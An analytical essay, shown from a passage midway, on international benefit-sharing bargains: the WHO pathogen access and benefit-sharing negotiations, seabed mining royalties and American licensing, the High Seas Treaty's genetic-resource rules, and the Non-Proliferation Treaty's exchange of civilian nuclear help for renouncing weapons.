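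That control makes it harder for scientists to combine sequences with other information, such as patient records and laboratory experiments, because each holder has its own terms and the data cannot move. Scientists often learn most from such combinations. The Africa Group replies that a European project, the Genomic Data Infrastructure, runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that the technology can be fast, but weaker evidence about how long it takes to register, agree terms and get a contract signed. A European research project may also have more staff and computing power than a laboratory in the middle of an outbreak.

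The hybrid model assumes that countries will also share pathogens by other routes. Physical samples would go through WHO's laboratory network, while sequences could go to various databases, as they do now. Users would have binding obligations that vary with the type of user and with whether there is an emergency or a pandemic. Alexandra Finch, of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, told an interviewer that this model best reflects how scientists behaved in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Some scientists used GenBank, which anyone can read without registering, and others used GISAID, which controls access, or Pathoplexus, which lets contributors restrict use for a limited time. Finch would add enforceable benefit-sharing obligations and permanent identifiers that show how people use the data.

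Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, a campaign group that supports the developing countries' position, objects that the hybrid model would let countries share samples without benefit-sharing conditions and put sequences in databases with anonymous users. WHO cannot send a contract to users it cannot identify. If a sequence is available with a contract in one database and without one in another, a company that wants to avoid obligations will use the second.

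The EU's position on contracts is less clear. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want, and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Yet Buder lists binding contracts as part of both models. The most likely explanation is that the EU accepts contracts with manufacturers but does not want to make every user sign one before getting access.

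### Attaching the obligation to market approval

James Love of KEI argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that negotiators are using the wrong kind of leverage. In his view, a company will not promise a fifth of its production in return for a virus it can get elsewhere. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to obtain, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the WHO system. Love would instead have governments require every manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a contract with WHO, whether or not it has used the system's samples or data.

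An invented example shows how much access to a virus sample would have to be worth for a company to sign the contract. The company can make a billion doses of vaccine a year at a cost of $4 each and sell them for $10, for a profit of $6 billion. If it signs, it donates 100 million doses, sells 100 million at cost and sells the other 800 million at full price. This reduces its annual profit by $1.6 billion, to $4.4 billion. If it can get an equally good sample without signing, it has no financial reason to sign. If signing lets it start selling earlier, it would need a head start of more than four months to make up for a year's loss. A shorter head start could be enough if the first company to sell a vaccine wins most of the orders.

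COVID-19 supports Love's argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days without owing anything in return. Berman and Sharma write that Moderna's vaccine drew on 176 sequences from other respiratory viruses, which came from countries including the United States, Britain, China and Thailand. Moderna designed the vaccine from the published COVID-19 genome, so their statement that the company used no sequences from that virus cannot be true of the vaccine as a whole. Their count probably covers only the sequences in a patent. Either way, no single country could have stopped the company by withholding a sample.

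H5N1 in Indonesia was different because companies needed physical samples and the virus had not spread between people. Love's objection is therefore strongest once a pathogen has spread to many countries or its genome is online. It is weaker in the first days of an outbreak, when one country may hold all the samples. Early warning also helps the rest of the world most in those days.

Developing countries make a similar point. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports how Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, answered the claim that manufacturers can get sequences anyway. Pakistan argued that finding a pathogen somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, said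 in September that what providers receive should be as clear in advance as what they give, and rejected the suggestion that this was unusual.

Lawful access is worth something to a company. Without an agreed system, a company would still face national laws restricting access to samples in 77 countries, and it could face claims later if it used material without permission. Its outside option is therefore worse than free access. But avoiding such claims is probably not worth $1.6 billion to a company that can download the sequence.

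Providers have more leverage over governments than over companies. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that many rich countries want to require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Some also want access to pathogens that might cause only a lesser emergency, without promising to supply products during one. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that as long as rich countries object to access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. Such a refusal can work even if companies have other sources of pathogen data, such as foreign databases, because those sources can't replace a government's report on the first day of an outbreak.

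The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, proposes another safeguard in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026). Developing countries' sharing obligations would begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers had joined. This threshold would protect providers from the commitment problem that arose in the seed talks, but it would also let companies delay the system by staying out.

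Tying the obligation to market approval would avoid some of these difficulties. Regulators already know which companies want to sell a vaccine, and they would not need to trace which sequences went into it. Love argues that such tracing may become impossible as companies design products with AI models trained on millions of sequences. Scientists could also share data freely, because the obligation would no longer depend on access to it.

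In the invented example, the company would sign if countries that required a contract accounted for more than 27 per cent of its profit and it could not sell the same doses elsewhere. But early in a pandemic it probably could sell them elsewhere, because every country wants more vaccine than it can get. A small country that turned the company away would lose the vaccine, possibly without reducing the company's profit. The rule would work much better if most large markets applied it together, or once supply had caught up with demand.

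Even large countries might not carry out the threat. A government that refused to approve an effective vaccine because its maker had not signed with WHO would be letting its own citizens die to help people elsewhere, so companies would expect it to give in. Love's text makes this problem worse by limiting the requirement to products for the pathogen in question. Regulators therefore could not threaten a company's ordinary sales between pandemics, when refusing approval would do less harm. Love accepts that governments might ignore the rule in an emergency, as some put national interests first during COVID-19, but expects it to provide more leverage than access alone. Love also suggests that donors could buy only from companies that comply, which seems a more believable threat, at least where a donor can choose between several suppliers.

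Governments disagree about who should enforce the production shares. According to Love, the opposition comes from countries that do not want to do so or do not believe that others will. The United States, the world's largest drug market, was absent from the World Health Assembly for the first time in May 2026, according to KAS, the German foundation that published Buder's report. Rules on market approval in the Pandemic Agreement would not bind a country that stayed out of it, but a contract between WHO and an American company could still bind that company if it had a reason to sign.

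The two approaches can be combined. Love's proposal would leave contracts for access in place and add the market requirement as a minimum, so that WHO would not depend on access alone. Providers could keep their leverage at the start of an outbreak, and governments could use the market requirement once the pathogen had spread. However, a combined system would keep some of the restrictions on data that Love wants to avoid.

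### What the drug industry wants

Drug companies also want to separate access from benefits. In March 2024 their international federation, IFPMA, asked for free and unconditional access to pathogens and their sequences. In return it offered what it called mandatory commitments, including donating a share of vaccines and treatments as they were produced and charging poorer countries lower prices. Berman and Sharma describe this as a united position of manufacturers in rich and developing countries. The industry opposed a fee for using the system and warned that "coercion will not work".

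This offer would be valuable if companies kept to it. But once access is free and unconditional, providers cannot respond to a broken promise by withholding samples, so the offer would need another means of enforcement. Love's market requirement could provide one, although IFPMA's offer did not depend on such a requirement. Developing countries also objected that without cash contributions there would be no steady funding for shipping samples, maintaining databases and delivering vaccines. The influenza framework shows that companies can afford such a payment, at least at $28 million a year.

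The industry repeated its concern about access in July 2026. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) cites the recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks as evidence of a "clear shift away from open access systems", which IFPMA believes could harm research. Finch drew on the same outbreaks to argue for a mix of open and restricted databases. Both accounts suggest that countries and scientists are attaching conditions to some data before any annex requires it. If this continues, companies' outside option will worsen, and a contract with WHO will become more attractive.

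### After the November session

In September 2026, the negotiators agreed in principle to identify the pathogens that the system covers by using both a list and a risk assessment, so that it could include unknown diseases. Ramakrishnan also reports growing agreement that autumn on the steps a country would take after detecting a pathogen. It would assess the risk, then notify WHO, then make samples and sequences available through authorised bodies, with permanent identifiers attached. Countries had not agreed on whether any of this would be a legal duty.

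They met again from 2 to 13 November. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefit-sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But after nine rounds there was still no agreement. Further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, and the annex is supposed to be ready for the World Health Assembly in May.

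*Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)* explains that if the assembly adopts the PABS annex, at least 60 countries must then ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it enters into force. WHO would also have to persuade manufacturers to sign contracts. Under the influenza framework, fewer than half of the vaccine and antiviral makers had signed after 11 years.

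## The deep seabed and the high seas

The minerals of the deep seabed lie beyond national borders, so no country controls them as Indonesia controlled its virus samples, and any state with the right ships and equipment could collect them. But other states can refuse to recognize a mining company's title to a site. The company has to spend heavily before it sells any metal, so it wants to know that nobody else may mine there and that banks and buyers will accept its title.

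Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982, made seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. Miners were mainly interested in nodules, lumps of rock on the sea floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They would get exclusive rights that every member recognised, and in return the rest of the world would get a share of the revenue, access to mining technology, and reserved sites.

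To get a licence, an applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserved one part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company, and licensed the other to the applicant. Because the Authority chose which part to reserve, an applicant who divided the area unevenly risked being left with the worse part.

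Coastal states made a separate trade over the outer continental shelf, which lies more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Many governments had regarded it as part of the common heritage. They accepted coastal states' rights over it, and in return certain coastal states must share some of what they earn from its minerals, oil and gas. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Bombaka and Tippet describe this trade as a political compromise.

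### Terms that changed before the first mine

In 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Convention because of its seabed rules, which would have required private miners to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. Other industrial states shared many of the American objections, and most of them did not ratify. The United States also had an alternative, because a 1980 law allowed it to license its own companies to mine in international waters.

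By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force on 16 November 1994. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without the states that had the money and the mining companies. Governments therefore negotiated an Implementation Agreement, which rewrote much of Part XI before the Convention took effect. The Centre for International Law's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (2015) reproduces the new rules on technology and production, and ECOLEX, a database of environmental law, summarises the rest.

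| Subject | 1982 terms | Terms since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must transfer it to the Enterprise and developing countries | No such duty; states promote training and scientific cooperation |
| Output | A ceiling on seabed production, to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling; ordinary trade rules apply |
| The Enterprise | Members must help to finance its first mine | No such duty; it begins with joint ventures |
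| Payments by miners | 5 per cent of the value of the metals, later 12 per cent, or a lower charge plus a share of profits | Rates to be set later, in line with those for mining on land |
| Future changes | A review conference could amend the system by a three-quarters majority | No such power |
| Reserved sites | Half of each proposed area | Still in force |

The UN General Assembly affirmed that the agreement and Part XI would apply "as a single instrument", so countries could not join on the old terms.

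The seabed talks give only limited support to the idea that shares are easier to agree on before anyone knows what a resource is worth, when nobody yet has much to lose. Governments in 1982 did not know the value of the nodules, but they knew which countries had the companies to mine them. Those countries could see which terms would hurt them most, and the terms later dropped were largely these. The principle of common ownership and the reserved sites survived.

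The terms were also easier to drop because no mining had begun. No country was yet receiving royalties or technology, so none had to give up income it relied on. By 1994, low metal prices had pushed the first mine far into the future. Developing countries gave up a claim to distant and uncertain benefits, and gained members who could pay for the Authority. The end of the Cold War had also made many governments friendlier to free markets, and it is impossible to tell from a single case which of these changes mattered most. Promises to share future AI profits could be revised in the same way.

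*The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI* (Brown 1995) described the revision as removing the obstacle that had kept the main industrial powers out. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within a few years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or joined the Convention. Developing countries had therefore made permanent concessions partly to satisfy a state that kept the option of acting outside the Convention.

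### What the Authority could pay out

No company has begun commercial mining on the international seabed, and the Authority has not yet set a royalty. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a financial model for the Authority in which a miner pays 2 per cent of the value of the metals for the first five years of production and 6 per cent after that. Each rate is at most half the corresponding 1982 rate for miners who paid only a charge on production.

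Bombaka, a lawyer, and Tippet, an economist, used this model to estimate what each country would receive. Greenpeace International, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their report and published it in February 2026. Bombaka and Tippet expanded an earlier illustration from two mines to six, with three opening in 2028 and three in 2031. The table gives their yearly figures in 2018 dollars.

| | Three mines, 2028–2030 | Six mines at full production, 2036–2056 |
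|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal | $5,550 million | $16,050 million |
| Royalty | $111 million (2%) | $963 million (6%) |
| The Authority's running costs | −$13 million | −$13 million |
| Compensation for countries that mine on land | −$28 million | −$241 million |
| Left to share | $70 million | $709 million |

The first column is already out of date, since the Authority has no mining rules and three mines are unlikely to open in 2028. Bombaka and Tippet divided the money using a formula from a 2025 report that the economist Dale Squires wrote for the Authority's Finance Committee. The formula gives larger shares to poorer and more vulnerable countries. At full production the average African country would receive $3.4 million a year, Brazil $23.6 million and the average Pacific island state $468,000. Zambia's payment would equal 0.014 per cent of its current GDP.

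The Pacific figure looks small partly because few people live there. Nauru would get $203,000, or about $17 for each of its roughly 12,000 people, while Nigeria's $19.2 million comes to about 8 cents per person. The formula gives very small states more per person, but no formula could make the payments large, because $709 million is about 9 cents a year for each person in the world.

Bombaka and Tippet also stress that mining companies would keep 94 to 98 per cent of the revenue. That share ignores the cost of mining, as they acknowledge, so it is a poor measure of how the two sides would divide the gains. A 6 per cent royalty would take 30 per cent of the profit if costs were 80 per cent of revenue, and more than the entire profit if costs were 95 per cent. Reliable cost figures are not public, so nobody can yet tell how far the proposed royalty is from an equal split.

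They also compare seabed revenue with tuna revenue. The Marshall Islands earns about $31 million a year by charging fishing fleets for access, more than 2,800 times the $11,000 it would get from the first three mines and about 280 times the $111,000 it would get at full production. The bargaining account can explain this gap. The Marshall Islands can exclude boats from its own waters, but it has only a small share of a common claim to the international seabed.

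The payments could also be lower than these estimates, which deduct nothing for the Enterprise. Under the Finance Committee's proposals, mining revenue would first cover the Authority's administration, then the Enterprise and assistance to countries that mine on land. Anything left would go into a Common Heritage Fund for research, training and capacity-building, and governments might not receive any cash. Bombaka and Tippet object that there is no guaranteed minimum payment. They argue that training would become the main benefit because there is little money to share, not because countries had chosen it.

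Bombaka and Tippet conclude that a global moratorium is the most coherent position. Their figures weaken the claim that mining would make poor countries noticeably richer. But small payments alone are not a reason to ban mining, and Bombaka and Tippet accept that low revenue is not the main objection. The case for a ban depends more on damage to deep-sea life, which they leave to other studies.

### Mining under an American licence

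In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters. Soon afterwards The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine. Two of its other subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the Authority. Both were exploring sites reserved for developing countries, so those sites had become part of a Canadian company's business.

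The company was probably motivated more by delay than by royalties. In June 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed that deadline, and its Council ended another meeting without rules in July 2026, according to *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again* (Hutchins, 2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) points out that governments are trying to regulate an activity that nobody has undertaken before. Without rules, the Authority cannot yet offer the secure mining licence that miners were to receive under the 1982 bargain.

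The American process has moved faster. In August 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a combined application from The Metals Company for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision by mid-December. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, said in June that its application had cleared an early check. Conservation groups sued NOAA in September over its certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company. They say the agency withheld documents that the public had a right to see, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration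 Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups.

A mine with only an American licence would owe the Authority nothing. On Bombaka and Tippet's figures, the Authority would lose about $160 million a year in royalties from each such mine at full production. The United States does charge for access where it can exclude others. In November 2026 it awarded its first exploration leases in its own federal waters, where a company had bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

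Other states have defended the Authority but have done little to discourage leaving it. At the July session, its members unanimously supported its exclusive right to regulate mining in the international seabed, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026). They also discussed asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the Convention.

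The Authority's Council had already ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries responded with the first lawsuits against the Authority in the tribunal's seabed chamber. On 18 July 2026 the chamber issued interim orders, which do not decide the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Later that month the Authority extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

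The lawsuits suggest that The Metals Company still values its contracts with the Authority, perhaps as insurance in case other countries refuse to recognise an American permit. The Authority could use this as leverage by making the company choose between the two systems. The extension lets the company keep both options open for now, although the Authority may have had legal reasons for granting it.

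More than 40 governments, including those of Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, support a moratorium on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The proposed payments give them little reason to change their minds. Brazil, for example, would give up at most $23.6 million a year, or 0.0014 per cent of its GDP. MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) describes a renewed push for a ban in November, before the UN climate conference. A ban under the Convention would not bind the United States, however, and further delay at the Authority makes an American licence more attractive to companies.

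The United States has had this outside option since 1980. The option became more valuable as demand for the metals grew and after a government less concerned about other states' objections took office. Its full value is still uncertain, because no company has mined under an American permit or tested whether foreign banks, insurers and buyers would accept the metal.

### Genetic material from the high seas

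The 1982 Convention has no specific rules on genetic material from the sea beyond national borders. Countries disagreed for years about whether it was common heritage, like the nodules, or free for anyone to take, like fish on the high seas. In 2011 they agreed to negotiate the issue together with marine protected areas, environmental assessments and help for poorer countries. Governments that mainly wanted protected areas therefore had to negotiate benefit-sharing too, which gave developing countries some leverage even though they had no samples to withhold.

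The result was the High Seas Treaty of 2023, whose text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2023). No state may claim sovereignty over the material, so collectors do not need a provider's consent as they would under the Nagoya Protocol. Instead, their governments must ensure that they share information in four steps:

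1. Six months before collecting, or as early as possible, they notify a central clearing-house of where they will go, what they are looking for, and how scientists from developing countries could take part. The system then issues an identifier for the samples.
2. Within a year of collecting, they report where they are keeping the samples and the sequence data.
3. Within three years of starting to use the material, they place it and its sequences in collections and databases that the public can access.
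4. If the work leads to publications, patents or products, they report these, along with sales figures where available.

This costs much less than negotiating a contract for each sample, and developing countries get the data whether or not anyone makes a profit. But open data most benefits countries with laboratories that can use it. A company can also download the sequences without collecting any samples, and the treaty requires governments to report the company's use of the sequences only "where practicable".

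The money comes first from governments. Each developed party must pay into a special fund every year, at half of what it contributes to the treaty's budget. If the budget were $10 million and a country's share were 8 per cent, it would owe $800,000 for the budget and another $400,000 for the fund. If developed countries together covered 70 per cent of the budget, the fund would receive $3.5 million a year. This money does not depend on anyone developing a successful drug. It also avoids the main weakness of the Cali Fund, because a government that has ratified the treaty cannot leave payment to others. But like the influenza framework's partnership contribution, the amount depends on the treaty's running costs, not on what companies earn.

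The parties can later replace these payments with a system based on use, such as a percentage of sales or a fee that rises with a country's overall activity. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide. Any party may delay its own move to the new system for up to four years, but must keep making the old payments meanwhile. Countries that expect to pay more therefore have time to adjust.

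When a country joins, it can also opt out of applying the treaty to new uses of material collected before the treaty took effect. Belgium did so, according to the UN Treaty Collection. If many countries with large collections do the same, much of the material that companies already hold will carry no obligation to share benefits.

The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026 and had 100 parties by September, including Germany, Canada and Australia, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). It has delivered little so far. By 18 July, the United Nations' *Pre-collection notification under article 12, paragraph 2* (2026) listed one planned collection, which Ireland had notified two days earlier. In September, Di Dio's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2026) still described the clearing-house as a "future" system. National rules also differ. Britain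 asks for seven months' notice instead of six, according to CETAF's guide for natural history collections, *BBNJ Implementation on MGR and DSI* (2026).

No one can yet calculate what developed countries owe the fund, because the parties have not adopted a budget. They will hold their first conference in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. In *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026), the Institute for Security Studies expects the conference to set up the secretariat and decide how to activate the treaty's funds.

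## Nuclear technology in return for renouncing weapons

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers them civilian nuclear technology and commits the countries that already have the bomb to negotiate towards disarmament. But civilian nuclear technology can help a country break its promise. As early as 1946, an American government report found that atomic weapons and atomic energy depend on the same industry and technology, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

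In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but suppliers preferred to deal with countries one by one, and the agency never handled much fuel. An American policy paper of that year argued that leadership in peaceful uses would make other countries readier to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

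Countries that imported reactors in this period accepted safeguards on what they bought. They did not have to renounce weapons, so a government could run an imported reactor under inspection and build a bomb elsewhere. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much more.

### Who owes what

| Article | Who owes it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| II | Members without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them |
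| III | Members without nuclear weapons | To accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material |
| III | All members, as suppliers | To supply nuclear material and equipment to countries without weapons only under safeguards |
| IV | All members, especially those with the technology | To help others use nuclear energy peacefully, with regard for the needs of developing areas |
| VI | All members, but in practice the nuclear powers | To negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming |

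The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which had all tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

The duties of the members without nuclear weapons are much more precise, and inspectors can check them by counting fuel rods. Article IV names no sum, product or deadline for sharing technology, and a nuclear power can negotiate over disarmament for decades without dismantling anything. The timing also favours the nuclear powers, because the other members renounce weapons on joining and can only hope for disarmament later. Those members originally had some protection against this commitment problem, since the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless members extended it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a package that included stronger reviews and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons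 of mass destruction. After that, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

Article IV also describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" but does not specify whether this covers enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a typical bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country that masters either for civilian reasons is much closer to a weapon. Iran has cited Article IV to defend its enrichment.

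### What members have received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for training, equipment and expert advice in about 150 countries and territories. In the early 2020s its main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per recipient. Much of this money supports work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. A large power reactor costs several billion euros, so the programme can help a country plan a nuclear industry but cannot pay for one. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, whereas IAEA members must pay for inspections through the regular budget. Developing countries have long complained about this difference.

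*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes this support as an incentive to take part and suggests that AI agreements could offer something similar. But it is a weak incentive to join the NPT, because it depends on IAEA membership. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, but they can receive support because they are IAEA members.

Reactors and fuel come from separate deals between governments or companies. The United States has 26 agreements on civilian nuclear trade, covering 50 countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The terms vary. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted more intrusive inspections and promised neither to enrich uranium nor to reprocess fuel. Saudi Arabia repeatedly refused both conditions. Writing in the journal, a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements infers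 from press coverage that the United States dropped them in its recent deal with Saudi Arabia. The former official adds that rival suppliers demand less, which weakens American leverage.

Suppliers have more leverage when they act together. By Miller's count, only 12 countries made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that has asked buyers since 1992 to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Suppliers can stop a benefit that a country already depends on, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, unlike a genetic sequence, which a company can download once and use for ever.

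Countries that supply nuclear technology have not reserved their help for the most faithful members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies tended to help other democracies. The results gave very little support to the idea that non-proliferation norms guide these choices. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's thesis and an earlier version of the work, found no significant support for the ideas that oil producers receive more help or that new suppliers behave differently.

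### Why countries joined

If the NPT is a bargain over technology and disarmament, members should get noticeably more technology than outsiders and cooperate less when the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Political scientists have proposed other explanations of the treaty, with different implications.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes an arrangement in which the leading powers choose whom to reward. A single treaty is an efficient way to sign up countries that lose little by renouncing weapons. Countries that would lose more get separate deals, and those that would demand too much in return stay outside. On this view, rewards should vary with how hard a country is to persuade.

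*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) describes the treaty as cooperation between the superpowers. Each lost influence when smaller countries got the bomb, so each had a reason to restrain its own allies and let the other do the same. This explanation predicts that rivals will work together to prevent proliferation even when they agree on little else. A fourth explanation is that countries protected by a nuclear-armed ally have less need for a bomb and risk losing that protection if they build one.

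The drafting history fits the collusion account fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the ban on spreading weapons between themselves, and the identical drafts they presented in August 1967 contained no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one the following month. This suggests that other countries wanted something in return, but also that the superpowers saw disarmament as a concession rather than the treaty's purpose.

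Taiwan and South Korea show how several explanations can apply to one case. Both had weapons programmes in the 1970s and gave them up late in that decade, after the United States threatened to withdraw military protection, aid and nuclear supplies. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on the American demands said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The superpower was restraining its own ally, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But the threat to cut off fuel worked only because Taiwan had already received civilian technology.

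Sweden is a better test because it was neutral and had no formal guarantee to lose. According to Miller, it set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Swedish officials then concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. These needed American fuel, which came with inspections, and the United States kept the price low to encourage this choice. Dependence on imports was a significant reason Sweden turned against the bomb, though not the only one.

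Disarmament is harder to defend as a reason for joining the treaty. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow after the Cold War. No member has left over the slow pace of the remaining cuts. This may be because members also benefit from their neighbours' restraint, which the bargain over technology leaves out. A country that fears a regional arms race can gain from the treaty even if it receives no reactors and the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

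Many members also gave up very little, since they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tried to account for countries' interest in weapons before they ratified, and still found that ratification reduced the chance that a country would pursue them. The treaty therefore probably has some effect of its own. But a country whose restraint nobody doubts has little to offer in exchange, so €600,000 a year in technical help is about what one would expect it to receive.

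Countries that could credibly build or keep nuclear weapons have received more for renouncing them. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT. In return, it received reactor fuel, financial help and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, when Ukraine no longer had warheads to bargain with.

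Most states that were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons probably did so because of superpower pressure and security guarantees, and many of the others probably agreed because they had little to give up. Access to nuclear technology mattered less as a reward for signing than as something suppliers could later threaten to cut off.

### Does civilian help spread weapons?

The exchange would defeat its purpose if civilian technology helped countries build bombs. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), which used the same collection of more than 2,000 agreements, found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk, and Fuhrmann wrote that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

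In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) separated the IAEA's technical cooperation on the fuel cycle, which includes work on uranium and used fuel, from its projects in fields such as medicine. They found that countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1972. This result is uncomfortable for the agency, which both provides the help and inspects for its misuse.

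Miller studied power reactors and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 and record whether it began pursuing weapons the following year. The numbers of programmes below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Status of power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
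| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Counting reactors under construction reverses the result. Over 20 years, a yearly chance of 0.20 per cent adds up to about 4 per cent, and one of 0.51 per cent to almost 10 per cent. But the higher figure is based on only four programmes, including Iran's, which began while construction of the country's power reactor was suspended.

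Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrialised, which could make them better able to build weapons anyway. Miller controlled for income and industry using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor multiplies the odds of an event. Having a reactor in operation or under construction multiplied the yearly odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, but this was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. Across nine versions of the model, seven estimates for nuclear energy were negative, and none was significant at the 5 per cent level.

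Nuclear energy programmes also did not clearly help countries finish a bomb. Of the countries that sought one after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. These figures count North Korea among the countries without a programme, which is doubtful because it had a power reactor under construction, though only for about a year. If it is counted as having had a programme, the success rates become five out of ten and two out of seven.

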